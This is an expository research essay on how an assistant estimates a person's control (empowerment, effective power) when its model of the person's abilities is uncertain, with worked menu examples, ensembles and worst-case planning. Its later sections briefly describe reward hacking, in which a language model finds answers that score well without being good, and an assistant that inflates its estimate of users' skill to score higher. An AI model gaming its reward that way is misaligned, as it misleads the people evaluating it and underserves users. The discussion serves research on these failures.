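# Estimating how much control a person has when the model of their abilities is uncertain

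## How an assistant estimates a person's control, and how the estimate goes wrong

In most designs, an AI assistant works towards a goal that the user states or that the assistant infers from the user's behaviour. A smaller line of research drops the goal and has the assistant choose whichever action leaves the person with the most control over what happens next. The reasoning is that someone with more control can reach more of the things they may turn out to want. A robot of this kind could clear a blocked corridor without knowing which room the person is heading for.

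How much control a person has depends on the person as well as on the corridor. The assistant therefore needs a capability model, which describes how well this person turns intentions into results, given their skill, the noise in their actions and their rate of error. Designers usually have to guess at this model. Overestimating the person's ability tends to produce option clutter, in which the assistant offers more options than the person can use, while underestimating it tends to produce over-restriction, in which the assistant withholds options the person could have used. A designer can hedge by averaging several models, planning for the least favourable one, trusting the model less when it fits badly, or updating it from the person's behaviour. It is unclear whether these hedges guard against both errors or only make the assistant underrate people.

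### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the standard measure of control in 2005 and named it empowerment. It is the most information that a person's actions can carry about the states that follow, measured in bits. The definition comes from communication theory, where the capacity of a channel is the greatest amount of information a sender can get through it. Here the person is the sender, their actions are the signals, and the environment is the channel, noise included. In symbols,

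empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of [ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | a, s) ],

where s is the current state, a is an action or sequence of actions, S′ is the resulting state, and H is entropy, the uncertainty about S′ in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows what the person did. The second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The maximum runs over every way of spreading choices across the available actions.

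A person in a room with four open doors, each leading somewhere different, has an empowerment of 2 bits. If they use each door a quarter of the time, an observer has 2 bits of uncertainty about where they will end up before seeing their choice, and none after. If two of the doors open onto the same corridor, there are only three distinct outcomes, and empowerment falls to log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. Noise also lowers empowerment. Two buttons that always work give 1 bit, but if each button does the other's job one time in ten, they give only 0.53 bits.

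The list of available actions already includes a description of the person, even though the environment seems to determine the whole estimate. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ties an artificial agent's empowerment to the number of skills it can execute from a given state, which depends on its ability. The usual formula is generous about a human user's ability, because it gives a state the score that an ideal user of the available actions would earn. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes the maximisation in this formula as a way to score a state, not a model of what the human will do.

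### The person inside the estimate

The doors come from Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), who applied empowerment to human assistance. *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment) illustrates a robot that operates four doors around a person. Door A is too small for the person to pass, and door D leads to the same place as door C, so opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening B and C. To know that A is too small, the robot needs information about the person's body, which someone has to supply.

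In Du and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated person walks greedily towards a goal cell on a grid where heavy blocks stand in the way. The assistant can push blocks into free cells but doesn't know the goal. The researchers gave it a capability model with only one rule, that the person can step into any adjacent free cell. To score a position, the assistant samples 1,000 trajectories, counts the distinct states in which the person and the blocks end up, and takes the logarithm of that count. Over 100 trials the person reached the goal every time, both when two blocks had trapped them in a corner and when four had surrounded them in the centre. They took 5.24 steps on average in the first case and 4.8 in the second, compared with 4.1 and 1.91 when the assistant knew the goal.

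However, the simulated person could step into any free cell, so the assistant's model of their abilities was correct by construction. The experiment therefore does not show what happens to a person who tires, or who cannot fit through a gap that the assistant counts as free.

The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft using a main thruster and two side thrusters. Because positions in the game are continuous, counting distinct end states no longer makes sense, so Du and colleagues used a proxy. The program runs ten random trajectories from the current state and takes the variance of the lander's final positions, with a wide spread counting as high control. They acknowledge that this assumes the noise is uniform and small compared with the effect of the actions. Otherwise, a high variance could reflect chance rather than control, since a gust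 of wind can scatter the final positions just as a responsive thruster can.

This proxy models everyone as the same player, who presses buttons at random. In tests with simulated pilots, its benefit depended on how the pilot flew. One pilot took a wrong action 30% of the time. It landed in 30.7% of episodes when paired with an automatic copilot trained with a bonus for high-variance states, and in 8.5% when the copilot was trained without the bonus. For another pilot, which repeated its previous action with probability 0.85, the bonus made no real difference (37.3% with it, 38.4% without). A third pilot took no actions and a fourth never used the main thruster; both gained a little from a very low base.

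Du and colleagues then tested the copilots with 20 human players, who landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. This is good evidence that a crude estimate can help, but weaker evidence that the estimate measured anyone's control, because the bonus mostly rewarded stability, which helps nearly every beginner at this game. When the experimenters gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, keeping the craft controllable without landing it.

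Later methods take the person's behaviour from data, often without stating a capability model. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), for example, puts a pre-trained language model in the human's place, so the assumptions about the person's ability come from what that model has learned about how people write. That paper and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) both use a quantity called effective empowerment, which measures a person's influence under one policy. It differs from effective power, which counts goals.

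### Effective power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, object that channel capacity does not take goals into account, since a person can have a lot of influence over things they do not care about. Their alternative, effective power, measures how many of a person's possible goals they would attain, given the mistakes they make. (They call it "ICCEA power" and later "individual power".) Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive much the same measure from a list of axioms.

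The calculation has two steps. For each goal g in a wide family of possible goals, the assistant works out C(g), the chance that the person would attain g if they were pursuing it. A discount factor γ slightly below 1 shrinks this chance for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps counts as about 0.90. The assistant then combines the goals:

effective power = log2 Σ C(g)^ζ.

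The exponent ζ (zeta), the reliability preference, is a number above 1 that sets how much more a surely attainable goal counts than several doubtful ones. If a person can choose between two goals and be certain of attaining either, the sum is 2 and their power is 1 bit. If they can instead choose among four goals, each attainable with probability one half, the sum with ζ = 1 is again 2, and the two situations score the same. With ζ = 2, each of the four goals contributes only a quarter, so the sum is 1 and the person has 0 bits of power.

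Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, mainly for symmetry. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes at will has log2 k bits of control. If chance alone picks among the k outcomes, whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log2 k, which is the exact negative of log2 k only when ζ = 2. But ζ also determines how many mistakes by real software count as acceptable to its user, and the symmetry argument has no bearing on that.

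The capability model affects the estimate through C(g). In the 2025 paper, the assistant treats human behaviour as a mixture of habit and deliberate choice. The deliberate part follows the Boltzmann rule, under which a person picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × value). The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the modelled person picks the better option, from choosing at random when β = 0 to almost always choosing the better option when β is large. The full model also has terms for the person's habits and for their beliefs about what other people will do, and any of these can be wrong.

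Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared effective power with empowerment and proved that effective power gives a lower bound on empowerment, because a person who can reliably attain many distinct goals must have actions that carry information about the outcome. High empowerment does not guarantee high effective power, so an assistant that maximises empowerment can choose an interface that gives the person broad influence over details irrelevant to their goals, even when another interface would let them attain every goal they might hold. In randomly generated one-step environments, the two measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. They also note that results computed under a model of the human apply to the actual human only as far as the model is accurate.

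### A menu for two users

The simplest case in which β matters is choosing the length of a menu. An assistant chooses a number k and shows the person k options. Each option is certain to fulfil a different goal, and the person wants exactly one of them. Both papers by Heitzig and Potham give the answer, and the derivation is short.

Give the wanted option the value 1 and every other option the value 0. Under the Boltzmann rule the wanted option has weight e^β and each of the k − 1 others has weight 1, so the person picks correctly with probability

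p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

This holds whichever option they happen to want, so the sum in the power formula has k equal terms, and

effective power = log2(k · p^ζ) = log2 k + ζ log2 p.

(The discount factor lowers every menu's score by the same amount and drops out of the comparison.) A longer menu raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives 1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), and therefore

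best k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

An assistant that maximised empowerment would make the menu as long as possible, because an ideal user gets log2 k bits from k working options. Effective power instead peaks at a menu length determined by β.

In a hypothetical example with ζ = 2, a novice has β = 2 and a skilled user of the same program has β = 4. The figures for both are calculated from the published formula, not measured. With only two options on the screen, the novice would pick the right one 88% of the time and the skilled user 98% of the time. Their best menus differ much more, because the best menu size grows exponentially with β. It is about 6 options for the novice and about 54 for the skilled user.

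| | Menu of 6 | Menu of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Novice (β = 2) | correct 60% of the time, 1.09 bits | correct 12% of the time, −0.31 bits |
| Skilled user (β = 4) | correct 92% of the time, 2.33 bits | correct 51% of the time, 3.80 bits |
| Empowerment, either user | 2.58 bits | 5.75 bits |

*Arithmetic from Heitzig and Potham's formula with ζ = 2; the last row is log2 k.*

The top right-hand cell shows option clutter. An assistant that mistakes the novice for a skilled user shows 54 options and estimates the novice's power at 3.80 bits. The novice finds the right option only about one time in eight and actually has −0.31 bits, less than the 0 bits they would have if the program did one fixed thing every time. For this person, any menu of more than 40 options is worse than having no choice.

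The left-hand cell in the skilled user's row shows over-restriction. The assistant mistakes the skilled user for a novice and shows only 6 options. The user picks correctly 92% of the time, so a designer who looked only at the error rate would see no problem. But the assistant has left out 48 options that the user could have handled, and the user's power is 2.33 bits instead of a possible 3.80.

The novice loses 1.40 bits to clutter, and the skilled user loses 1.47 bits to restriction. These losses are nearly equal because ζ = 2, where the formula gives the same score to a menu that is too long by some factor and one that is too short by the same factor. A menu double or half the best length loses only 0.17 bits. Farther out, each further doubling of an overlong menu reduces the score by about ζ − 1 bits, and each further halving of a short one reduces it by about 1 bit. A designer who sets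 ζ above 2 therefore treats clutter as worse than restriction, and one who sets it below 2 does the reverse, perhaps without intending to.

### Mistakes that remain when the model is right

Suppose the assistant has the correct β. The person will still choose wrongly quite often. Substituting the best k into the formula for p gives

p = (ζ − 1)/ζ + 1/(ζk),

which for menus of any length is close to (ζ − 1)/ζ. With ζ = 2 that is roughly one half. The novice, at the best menu for a novice, is wrong 40% of the time, and the skilled user is wrong 49% of the time. Greater skill buys a longer menu and hardly any reduction in error. An assistant can thus follow the rule exactly, with a perfect capability model, and produce something that most people would call clutter.

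Raising ζ reduces errors but shortens the menus. To keep the error rate near 10%, a designer needs a ζ of about 10, which shrinks the skilled user's best menu from 54 options to 6 and the novice's to a single item. The skilled user also received 6 options when the assistant mistook them for a novice, so nobody could tell from the menu's length alone whether the designer underrated the user or only wanted to avoid mistakes.

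The rule also gives every wrong option the value zero, so picking the wrong font counts the same as deleting a file. It treats all wrong options as equally tempting, although people confuse similar ones, and it ignores the time it takes to read a long list. Heitzig and Potham handle mistakes elsewhere in their papers, partly by having the assistant ask for confirmation, but the menu rule's only parameters are β and ζ.

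### Hedges already in use

Heitzig and Potham do hedge against other kinds of uncertainty. The 2026 paper includes a parameter that penalises uncertainty about a person's future power. An appendix suggests building in a small chance that the robot breaks down or becomes corrupted, which should discourage it from making people dependent on it. The 2025 version includes a worst-case calculation in which the robot models the person as expecting the least helpful action that the robot has not ruled out. This calculation considers different robot actions but keeps the model of the person fixed. It is meant to give the robot a reason to make commitments.

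The assistant maximises power only "softly", choosing better-scoring actions more often without always taking the best. Heitzig and Potham justify this partly by the risk that an action seems empowering because of an error in the model. However, soft maximisation does not correct the error. If the assistant wrongly assumes β = 4 for the novice, the menus it samples will still cluster around lengths that suit someone whose β is 4.

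Heitzig and Potham's own experiment does not test this problem either. In a small gridworld, the robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the person's way. The learning method draws the simulated person's moves from the robot's model of that person, so the model was accurate by construction. Heitzig and Potham do warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, and so "wishful thinking", particularly about the parameters of human behaviour. An assistant that measures its success by estimated human power will score higher if it uses a β that is too large.

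As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of using an ensemble of capability models, or a worst-case estimate over them, to estimate human empowerment or effective power. The available evidence comes from related problems, mainly inferring what a person wants from what they do, predicting how a person will move, and supporting people's decisions. These results need to be applied with care, because a method that hedges against uncertainty about what people want does not necessarily hedge against uncertainty about what they can do.

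In an example of the first kind, Du and colleagues compared their gridworld assistant with one that kept a probability for each candidate goal and updated it after every move the person made. With two candidate goals, one of them correct, the second assistant succeeded in every trial, and the person needed fewer steps than with the empowerment method. When the true goal was missing from the list and the person started in the centre of the grid, its success rate fell to 55%. In the failures, the assistant pushed a block onto the cell the person was trying to reach. The person then waited beside the block, so the assistant had no further moves from which to learn that it was wrong.

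## Averaging over several models of the person

An assistant that does not know which capability model fits a person can use an ensemble of several, such as one model of a novice and one of a skilled user. It scores each action under every model and combines the scores. The result depends on which models the designer includes and on where in the calculation the assistant takes the average. In the menu example, averaging at a different point changes the best menu size from about 10 options to about 49.

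### Building an ensemble

The easiest way to build an ensemble is to take one model and vary its parameters. With the Boltzmann rule, for example, a designer could model four users by setting β to 1, 2, 3 and 4. But all four would err in the same way, by picking at random among the wrong options, and would differ only in how often they did so.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, offer a wider choice of models. They start from the Bellman equation, the standard formula for planning, and alter one term at a time. The equation values a situation by the best immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Softening the search for the best action gives the familiar model of a person who chooses noisily. Distorting the probabilities of outcomes gives an optimist, a pessimist or someone who overrates their control over chance events, and heavier discounting gives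 a short-sighted person. Each alteration has a parameter for its strength. An ensemble drawn from several of these families would cover people who err systematically as well as people who err at random.

Designers can also fit models to different people, as education researchers have long done. A simple student model treats each skill as either learned or unlearned and allows for lucky guesses. Other models add forgetting or use a neural network instead. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* combines fitting with variation by deriving teaching policies from the records of tens of thousands of online students and then testing those policies on simulated learners made stronger or weaker.

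A newer method uses language models to play the user. The ensemble consists of different language models, or of one model given different instructions about whom to imitate. This method needs no data from the person, so its accuracy depends on how closely language models behave like people.

### Averaging behaviour or averaging control

To estimate the person's empowerment from the ensemble, the assistant could compute the channel capacity under each model and average the results, or it could average the models' behaviour into one composite person and compute the channel capacity for that person. The second method never gives a higher figure than the first and usually gives a lower one.

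The reason follows from the definition of capacity. Let A be the person's action, S′ the resulting state, and M the model that is true of the person, drawn according to the ensemble's weights and independent of the action. Someone who sees S′ and also knows M cannot know less about the action than someone who sees only S′. In symbols,

I(A; S′) ≤ I(A; S′ | M),

where I is mutual information, the amount one quantity reveals about another, in bits. The left side belongs to the composite person and the right side is the weighted mean over the separate models. Now choose the spread of actions that suits the composite best. The left side becomes the composite's capacity, and the right side cannot exceed the mean of the separate capacities, because each of those is already a maximum. Capacity is therefore convex in the channel:

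capacity of the averaged channel ≤ average of the capacities.

Averaging the users' empowerment can give a different result from computing the empowerment of an averaged user. For example, with two buttons, a user who never presses the wrong one has 1 bit of empowerment, and a user who presses the wrong one 40% of the time has 0.03 bits. The mean is 0.51 bits. Averaging the two users' behavior gives a composite user who errs 20% of the time, which neither of them does, and who has only 0.28 bits. That figure would be correct for a person whose skill changed unpredictably from one press to the next.

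Averaging the models before computing empowerment can hide all of a person's control. Suppose two users have opposite key layouts, so the left key moves the cursor left for one and right for the other. Each has complete control and 1 bit of empowerment. In the averaged channel, either key sends the cursor either way half the time, so the capacity is zero. An assistant relying on that figure would over-restrict the person, because it would conclude that disconnecting both keys takes no control away from them.

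The averaged channel's value of zero is correct as a measure of what an assistant can learn from the keypresses if it must interpret them itself and has no idea which layout applies. The person's own control over the cursor is still 1 bit. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a related case, in which a robot helps a person who is still learning which of several choices gives the highest reward. The person can use their actions purely as a code for what they have learned, and the pair can then learn as fast as possible. If the robot decodes the actions with a different scheme from the one the person uses, performance can be arbitrarily bad.

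Averaging behaviour first lowered the estimate of empowerment for the two button users, but it raises the estimate of their effective power. In this example, each button fulfils one goal and the reliability preference ζ is 2. The perfect user attains each goal with certainty and has 1 bit. The other attains each goal 60% of the time and has log2(2 × 0.36), or −0.47 bits, so the mean is 0.26 bits. The composite attains each goal 80% of the time and has log2(2 × 0.64), or 0.36 bits. The composite scores higher because the power formula uses a logarithm, which makes one very poor result lower the mean more than one very good result raises it. The composite has no very poor result. When each user finds all the goals equally attainable, as in the menu, the effect always runs in this direction. A designer therefore cannot rely on averaging behaviour first to give a cautious estimate.

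Composite people cause a further problem in tasks with several steps. Suppose a user must get all ten steps of a task right. The perfect user always finishes, and the user with a 40% error rate finishes 0.6% of the time, so a user drawn at random from the pair finishes about 50% of the time. A composite who errs on 20% of steps finishes only 11% of the time. This figure is too low because using the composite amounts to drawing a new user at random for each step, when in fact one person with the same skill throughout does all ten. To avoid this error, the assistant has to model the whole task separately for each member of the ensemble before averaging anything.

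The same applies to the parts of a model. In the opposite-keys case, each user knows their own layout and can move the cursor wherever they like, so averaging their success rates gives a probability of 1 for each goal and an effective power of 1 bit. If the assistant averages the layouts and the users' pressing habits separately, it loses track of which habits go with which layout. The user then appears to reach each goal only half the time, and estimated effective power falls to −1 bit.

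### One menu, five averages

Suppose the assistant in the earlier menu example considers the novice (β = 2) and the skilled user (β = 4) equally likely, and must choose one menu without knowing which of them will use it. With ζ = 2, the published menu rule gives a different answer for almost every quantity the assistant might average.

| Quantity averaged | Best menu | Novice's power | Skilled user's power |
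|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal of the effective number of goals | 9.6 options | 1.02 bits | 2.88 bits |
| Power in bits | 18.5 options | 0.69 bits | 3.43 bits |
| The parameter β | 19.1 options | 0.69 bits | 3.43 bits |
| Probability of choosing correctly | 35.7 options | 0.13 bits | 3.74 bits |
| Effective number of goals | 48.6 options | −0.20 bits | 3.79 bits |
| (Each user's own best menu) | 6 and 54 options | 1.09 bits | 3.80 bits |

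*Arithmetic from Heitzig and Potham's formula with ζ = 2 and equal weights. Power is for the menu rounded to a whole number of options.*

When bits are averaged with ζ = 2 and equal weights, the best menu length is exactly the geometric mean of the two users' best lengths, √(6.4 × 53.6) ≈ 18.5. This menu is too long for the novice and too short for the skilled user by the same factor, about 2.9, and each loses around 0.4 bits.

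Averaging β gives nearly the same menu. The best length grows roughly as e^β, so the average of two β values gives roughly the geometric mean of their best lengths. This is an example of averaging a model's parameters instead of its outputs. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on the reward models used in training language models, lists parameter averaging among the existing ways to make such models more reliable on unfamiliar data. Averaging β saves computation when choosing the menu, but the assistant then plans for a person with β = 3 and discards its uncertainty about β.

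If a designer uses a mixture of the two users as the model of human behaviour, the power formula averages their probabilities of choosing correctly. It then treats doubt about who the person is in the same way as the person's own inconsistency. This may be the easiest method to implement, but it nearly doubles the menu, to about 36 options. At that length, the novice finds the right option 17% of the time and keeps almost none of the power they could have had.

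The last average uses the figure inside the logarithm, which Heitzig and Potham describe as an effective number of attainable goals. It favours the skilled user, whose number is much larger, because it adds absolute amounts. Lengthening the menu from 19 to 49 options raises the skilled user's effective number of goals from 10.7 to 13.9 and lowers the novice's from 1.6 to 0.9. The total rises by 2.4, so the assistant prefers the longer menu, although the novice loses nearly half of their effective number of goals and the skilled user gains less than a third. In bits, which measure proportional change, the novice's loss of 0.88 outweighs the skilled user's gain of 0.37.

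Changing the weights only partly fixes this. If nine in ten users are novices, averaging bits gives a menu of about 8 options, but averaging the effective number of goals still gives about 12, twice as many as suits the novices.

The first row of the table shows the opposite tendency. Heitzig and Potham's full objective averages over chance events using powers of one half, so that bad outcomes count for more. They do not apply this to uncertainty about the person's skill, but a designer could. With the relevant parameters all set to 1, the assistant would minimise the average reciprocal of the effective number of goals, and the menu would shrink to about 10. Larger parameters would bring it closer to the novice's 6. The same ensemble can therefore produce a menu that is too cluttered for the novice or too restrictive for the skilled user. Facts about the two users do not determine which,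 so the designer has to decide how to weigh a loss for one kind of user against a gain for another.

### Keeping the members apart

An alternative to averaging is to check whether a result holds under each model separately. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2017) does this for teaching software. Trying a new teaching policy, meaning a way of ordering lessons, on real students is expensive, so researchers often test it first on a simulated student. If the same student model is used to produce and test the policy, the result tends to overstate how well the policy works. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* instead uses a table with a row for each policy and a column for each student model, and fills each cell with the simulated learning outcome. A policy is worth trying on real students if it beats the alternative in every column. A policy that wins only under the model that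 produced it probably exploits a quirk of that model.

They applied the method to two cases, a tutoring program for fractions and a concept-learning task from earlier work. They reported that it could flag policies that might fail with real students as well as policies that might help them. The method screens policies before an experiment but does not replace the experiment, since all the student models could be wrong in the same way. Its strictness is also a drawback, because it would reject a change that greatly helps most simulated students but slightly harms one kind.

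Averaging over models can hide effects that have opposite signs. In *RL Reward Design in Personal Finance*, a student project for a Stanford course, Argento and Wu compared simulated tutors trained to satisfy a judge's preferences with tutors trained to raise quiz scores. The preference-trained tutors taught a wider range of topics under two student models and a narrower range under a third, a neural network. All three differences were statistically significant, but when Argento and Wu pooled the models, the effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). A course project is weak evidence about teaching, but the effects cancel here for the same reason as in the example of the opposite keys.

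The table method would compare two menu lengths under β = 2 and under β = 4, and adopt a change only if both users gained. It would allow a change from 3 options to 6, which helps both. Beyond 6 options, every extra option hurts the novice, while the skilled user keeps gaining up to 54, so the method would allow no further change in either direction. The method can show that the users' interests conflict, but someone else has to choose between them.

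### Training with many partners

A related approach trains the assistant with many different simulated partners. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues did this for a cooperative cooking game and called the method fictitious co-play. They trained several agents separately and saved copies at different stages of training, which gave them partners ranging from clumsy to expert without any data from people. They then trained the assistant to play well with all of them. With human partners, it scored higher than both an assistant trained with copies of itself and one trained with a model fitted to human play.

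This is some of the better evidence for ensembles, because the test involved real people and the fitted human model was a strong baseline. However, the test measured the team's score in a game with one known goal. An assistant can raise that score by doing most of the cooking itself and leaving its partner little to decide.

The population also has to vary in the ways that could make the robot fail. Copies from different stages of training vary mainly in skill, but Hadfield-Menell's mismatched codes differ in convention. Both people may be fully competent, and the robot still fails with the one whose signals it misreads. Adding less skilled and more skilled partners who all use the same code would not prepare the robot for someone who uses a different one.

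### What disagreement shows, and the errors members share

An ensemble gives a spread of estimates as well as an average, and a large spread can serve as a warning to the designer. In the menu example, the two models' estimates differ by 1.2 bits for a menu of 6 options and by 4.1 bits for a menu of 54, so the longer menu is riskier when β is unknown. But a small spread doesn't mean that the person has much control. The estimates are identical for a menu with one option, which gives the person no choice, because anybody can pick the only item on a list.

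Disagreement also misses any error that every member makes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out the mathematics for a neighbouring problem, in which several automatic judges score a language model's answers. Suppose there are J judges, each with error variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their mean score is then

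σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

If the judges' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging ten judges cuts the variance to a tenth of a single judge's. With ρ = 0.5, it cuts the variance to 0.55 of a single judge's, about what two independent judges would achieve, and averaging a hundred judges is hardly better than averaging ten. The expected disagreement is σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, which falls as ρ rises. The ensemble's estimate therefore looks most certain when the judges share most of their errors, which is also when averaging helps least.

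Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can recover the shared error from the scores alone. If we add some amount to the true quality of each answer and subtract the same amount from every judge's error on that answer, the scores do not change. They therefore fit the original and adjusted values equally well, and only outside information or an assumption about the form of the errors can tell the two apart.

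The same argument applies to capability models. Suppose the designer has overrated everybody, and the real novice has β = 1 and the real skilled user β = 3. The ensemble still contains β = 2 and β = 4, so everything computed from it stays the same, including the 19 options chosen by averaging bits and the spread of 2.7 bits between the models. With 19 options, the real novice finds the right one 13% of the time and has −1.6 bits. Averaging bits over the real values, β = 1 and β = 3, would have given 6 options.

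If the models differ only in β, they may all be wrong in the same way, because each assumes that people's mistakes are random. Chan and colleagues tested this assumption by simulating people with different systematic biases and having a program infer their goals from their behaviour. When the program treated a biased person's mistakes as random, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess, made before it saw any behaviour. Modelling the right type of bias worked better than assuming random mistakes, even when the strength of the bias was inexact. This suggests that including one model with the right type of bias may help more than including many with finely spaced values of β. However, the people in these experiments were simulated, and the program estimated their goals rather than their abilities.

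Research on reward models has the longest record of testing ensembles against a system that optimises for their score. A reward model estimates how much people would like a language model's answer, and developers train the language model to score well on it. The language model then tends to find answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles as a remedy, both during training and when picking the best of several answers. Ensembles beat single reward models, and ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onward generalised better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training. Some forms of reward hacking survived even in the more varied ensembles, because all the members made similar errors.

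*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result from training a language model on school mathematics problems with other models as judges and no answer key. Using several judges made the reward smoother than using one, but with prolonged training the reward still kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as it had with a single judge. Afrin and Shihab also cite recent findings of correlated failures across families of large language models, which limit how much a designer gains by using models from different suppliers. They report Gleave and Irving's older finding that the uncertainty estimated from an ensemble of reward models was only weakly related to the models' actual error.

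An assistant that maximises estimated human power is in a similar position, since it searches for actions that score highly under its models of the person. How much this matters depends on the size of the search. For errors without extreme outliers, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overestimate for the winning candidate has an upper bound that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from ten candidates to a thousand raises the search term in that bound by about 73%. An assistant that only chooses a menu length searches few options, so it has little room to exploit errors in its models. An assistant that designs whole interfaces, or learns its policy over millions of trials, has far more room and could settle on a design that every model in its ensemble wrongly predicts will be easy to use.

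### Simulated users compared with real ones

Two studies from 2026 compared people with language models playing users, and both found errors that many of the simulators share. Both used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from a customer, normally played by a language model. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer on 165 airline and retail tasks, using the same agent for both groups.

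The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulated customers being too easy to serve. The simulators supplied the relevant details at the start, stayed polite and worked around the agent's mistakes instead of objecting. Only 1% of messages from GPT-4o, a widely used model, were short, compared with 29% of people's messages. More capable language models were not reliably more realistic customers.

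An assistant that built its ensemble from such simulators would overestimate its users' abilities, and so would lean towards option clutter. If we treat the agent's success rate as the user's chance of attaining a goal and set ζ = 2, replacing 63.6% with 77.8% for every goal adds 0.58 bits to the estimate, however many goals there are. Such a uniform error would not affect the assistant's comparison of two menus, because it raises both scores equally.

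The actual errors are less regular. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the retail tasks. The simulated users made the agent look worse on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. An error that varies with difficulty does change which option the assistant prefers. The choice of language model for the simulator shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulators were also least accurate at simulating speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so an ensemble built from them would misjudge those groups more than others.

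Four of the 31 simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study were specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour, and the agent did worse with these than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated role-playing instructions, and these models mostly ranked low on their index of similarity to real users. If a designer mixed them with the more cooperative simulators so that the average success rate matched the human one on the tested tasks, the match would be a coincidence, and there would be no reason to expect it to hold on new tasks. Rewriting the instructions is not a reliable fix either. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave one simulator a persona based on their findings. Some of its behaviour became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

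These comparisons are limited evidence about ability. The participants were playing assigned roles. The success rates come from an automatic check, and participants judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded. The studies also measure how well the agent performed, which only partly reflects how much the customer could have done with more options. The difference between people and simulators is still informative, because both faced the same tasks and the same check.

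Zhou and colleagues conclude that agreement among several simulators cannot replace human testing for claims about people. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard. Such a test provides the outside information that Afrin and Shihab's proof shows is needed, but it is also noisy. Noise in a single outside measure cannot be distinguished from an error shared by the whole ensemble, so Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated. For the menu, a designer could record how often people undo a selection, and separately ask some of them to find a named option and count how often they succeed.

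## Planning for the least favourable model

An assistant that averages over capability models needs weights for them, and it often has no good source for these. The worst-case rule does without weights. For each action, the assistant works out the person's power under every model in its set and keeps only the lowest figure, the worst-case estimate. It then takes the action whose worst-case estimate is highest. With a for the assistant's action and m for a capability model, it looks for

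max over a of [ min over m of power(a, m) ].

A model that fits one user in a thousand therefore has the same influence as a model that fits nearly everybody.

### Origins in economics and control theory

Economists call the rule maxmin expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave it its standard foundation in 1989. Ordinary expected utility assumes that a person has one probability for each event. Gilboa and Schmeidler instead considered someone with a set C of probability distributions, who values an act f at

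J(f) = min over P in C of [ expected utility of f under P ].

They proved that a person's choices fit this formula exactly when they meet five conditions. The first three, which are standard, require that the preferences form a consistent ranking, are continuous, and rank an act at least as high as another if it does at least as well in every state of the world. The fourth, uncertainty aversion, means that someone indifferent between two acts finds a random mixture of them at least as good as either. The fifth, certainty-independence, means that mixing two acts with the same guaranteed outcome never changes which one the person prefers. Classical theory requires this for mixtures with any third act.

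The theorem starts from a person's preferences and derives the set. Unless the person is indifferent to everything, only one closed, convex set fits their choices. The designer of an assistant instead starts with some evidence about users and must decide which models to include in the set, and the theorem doesn't cover how to make that decision.

Borrowing the convex set also brings in every mixture of the original models. These mixtures don't change the worst-case expected utility, since the lowest value always occurs at one of the original models, but they can lower the worst-case empowerment. In the earlier example of two users with opposite key layouts, each user has 1 bit of empowerment, so the worst-case estimate is 1 bit. Adding the fifty-fifty mixture of the layouts to the set lowers the estimate to zero.

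Operations research applies the same idea to tasks with many steps. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which lists the states of a task, the available actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*, point out that the best plan can be very sensitive to these probabilities, and that estimates of them are often far from accurate. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, replaces the single estimate for each state and action with a set of possible ones. If the sets are "rectangular", meaning that the worst case at one step doesn't restrict the worst case at another, the planner can still work backwards from the end of the task one step at a time. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition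 Matrices*, describe a version that has the same upper limit on computation as the ordinary method.

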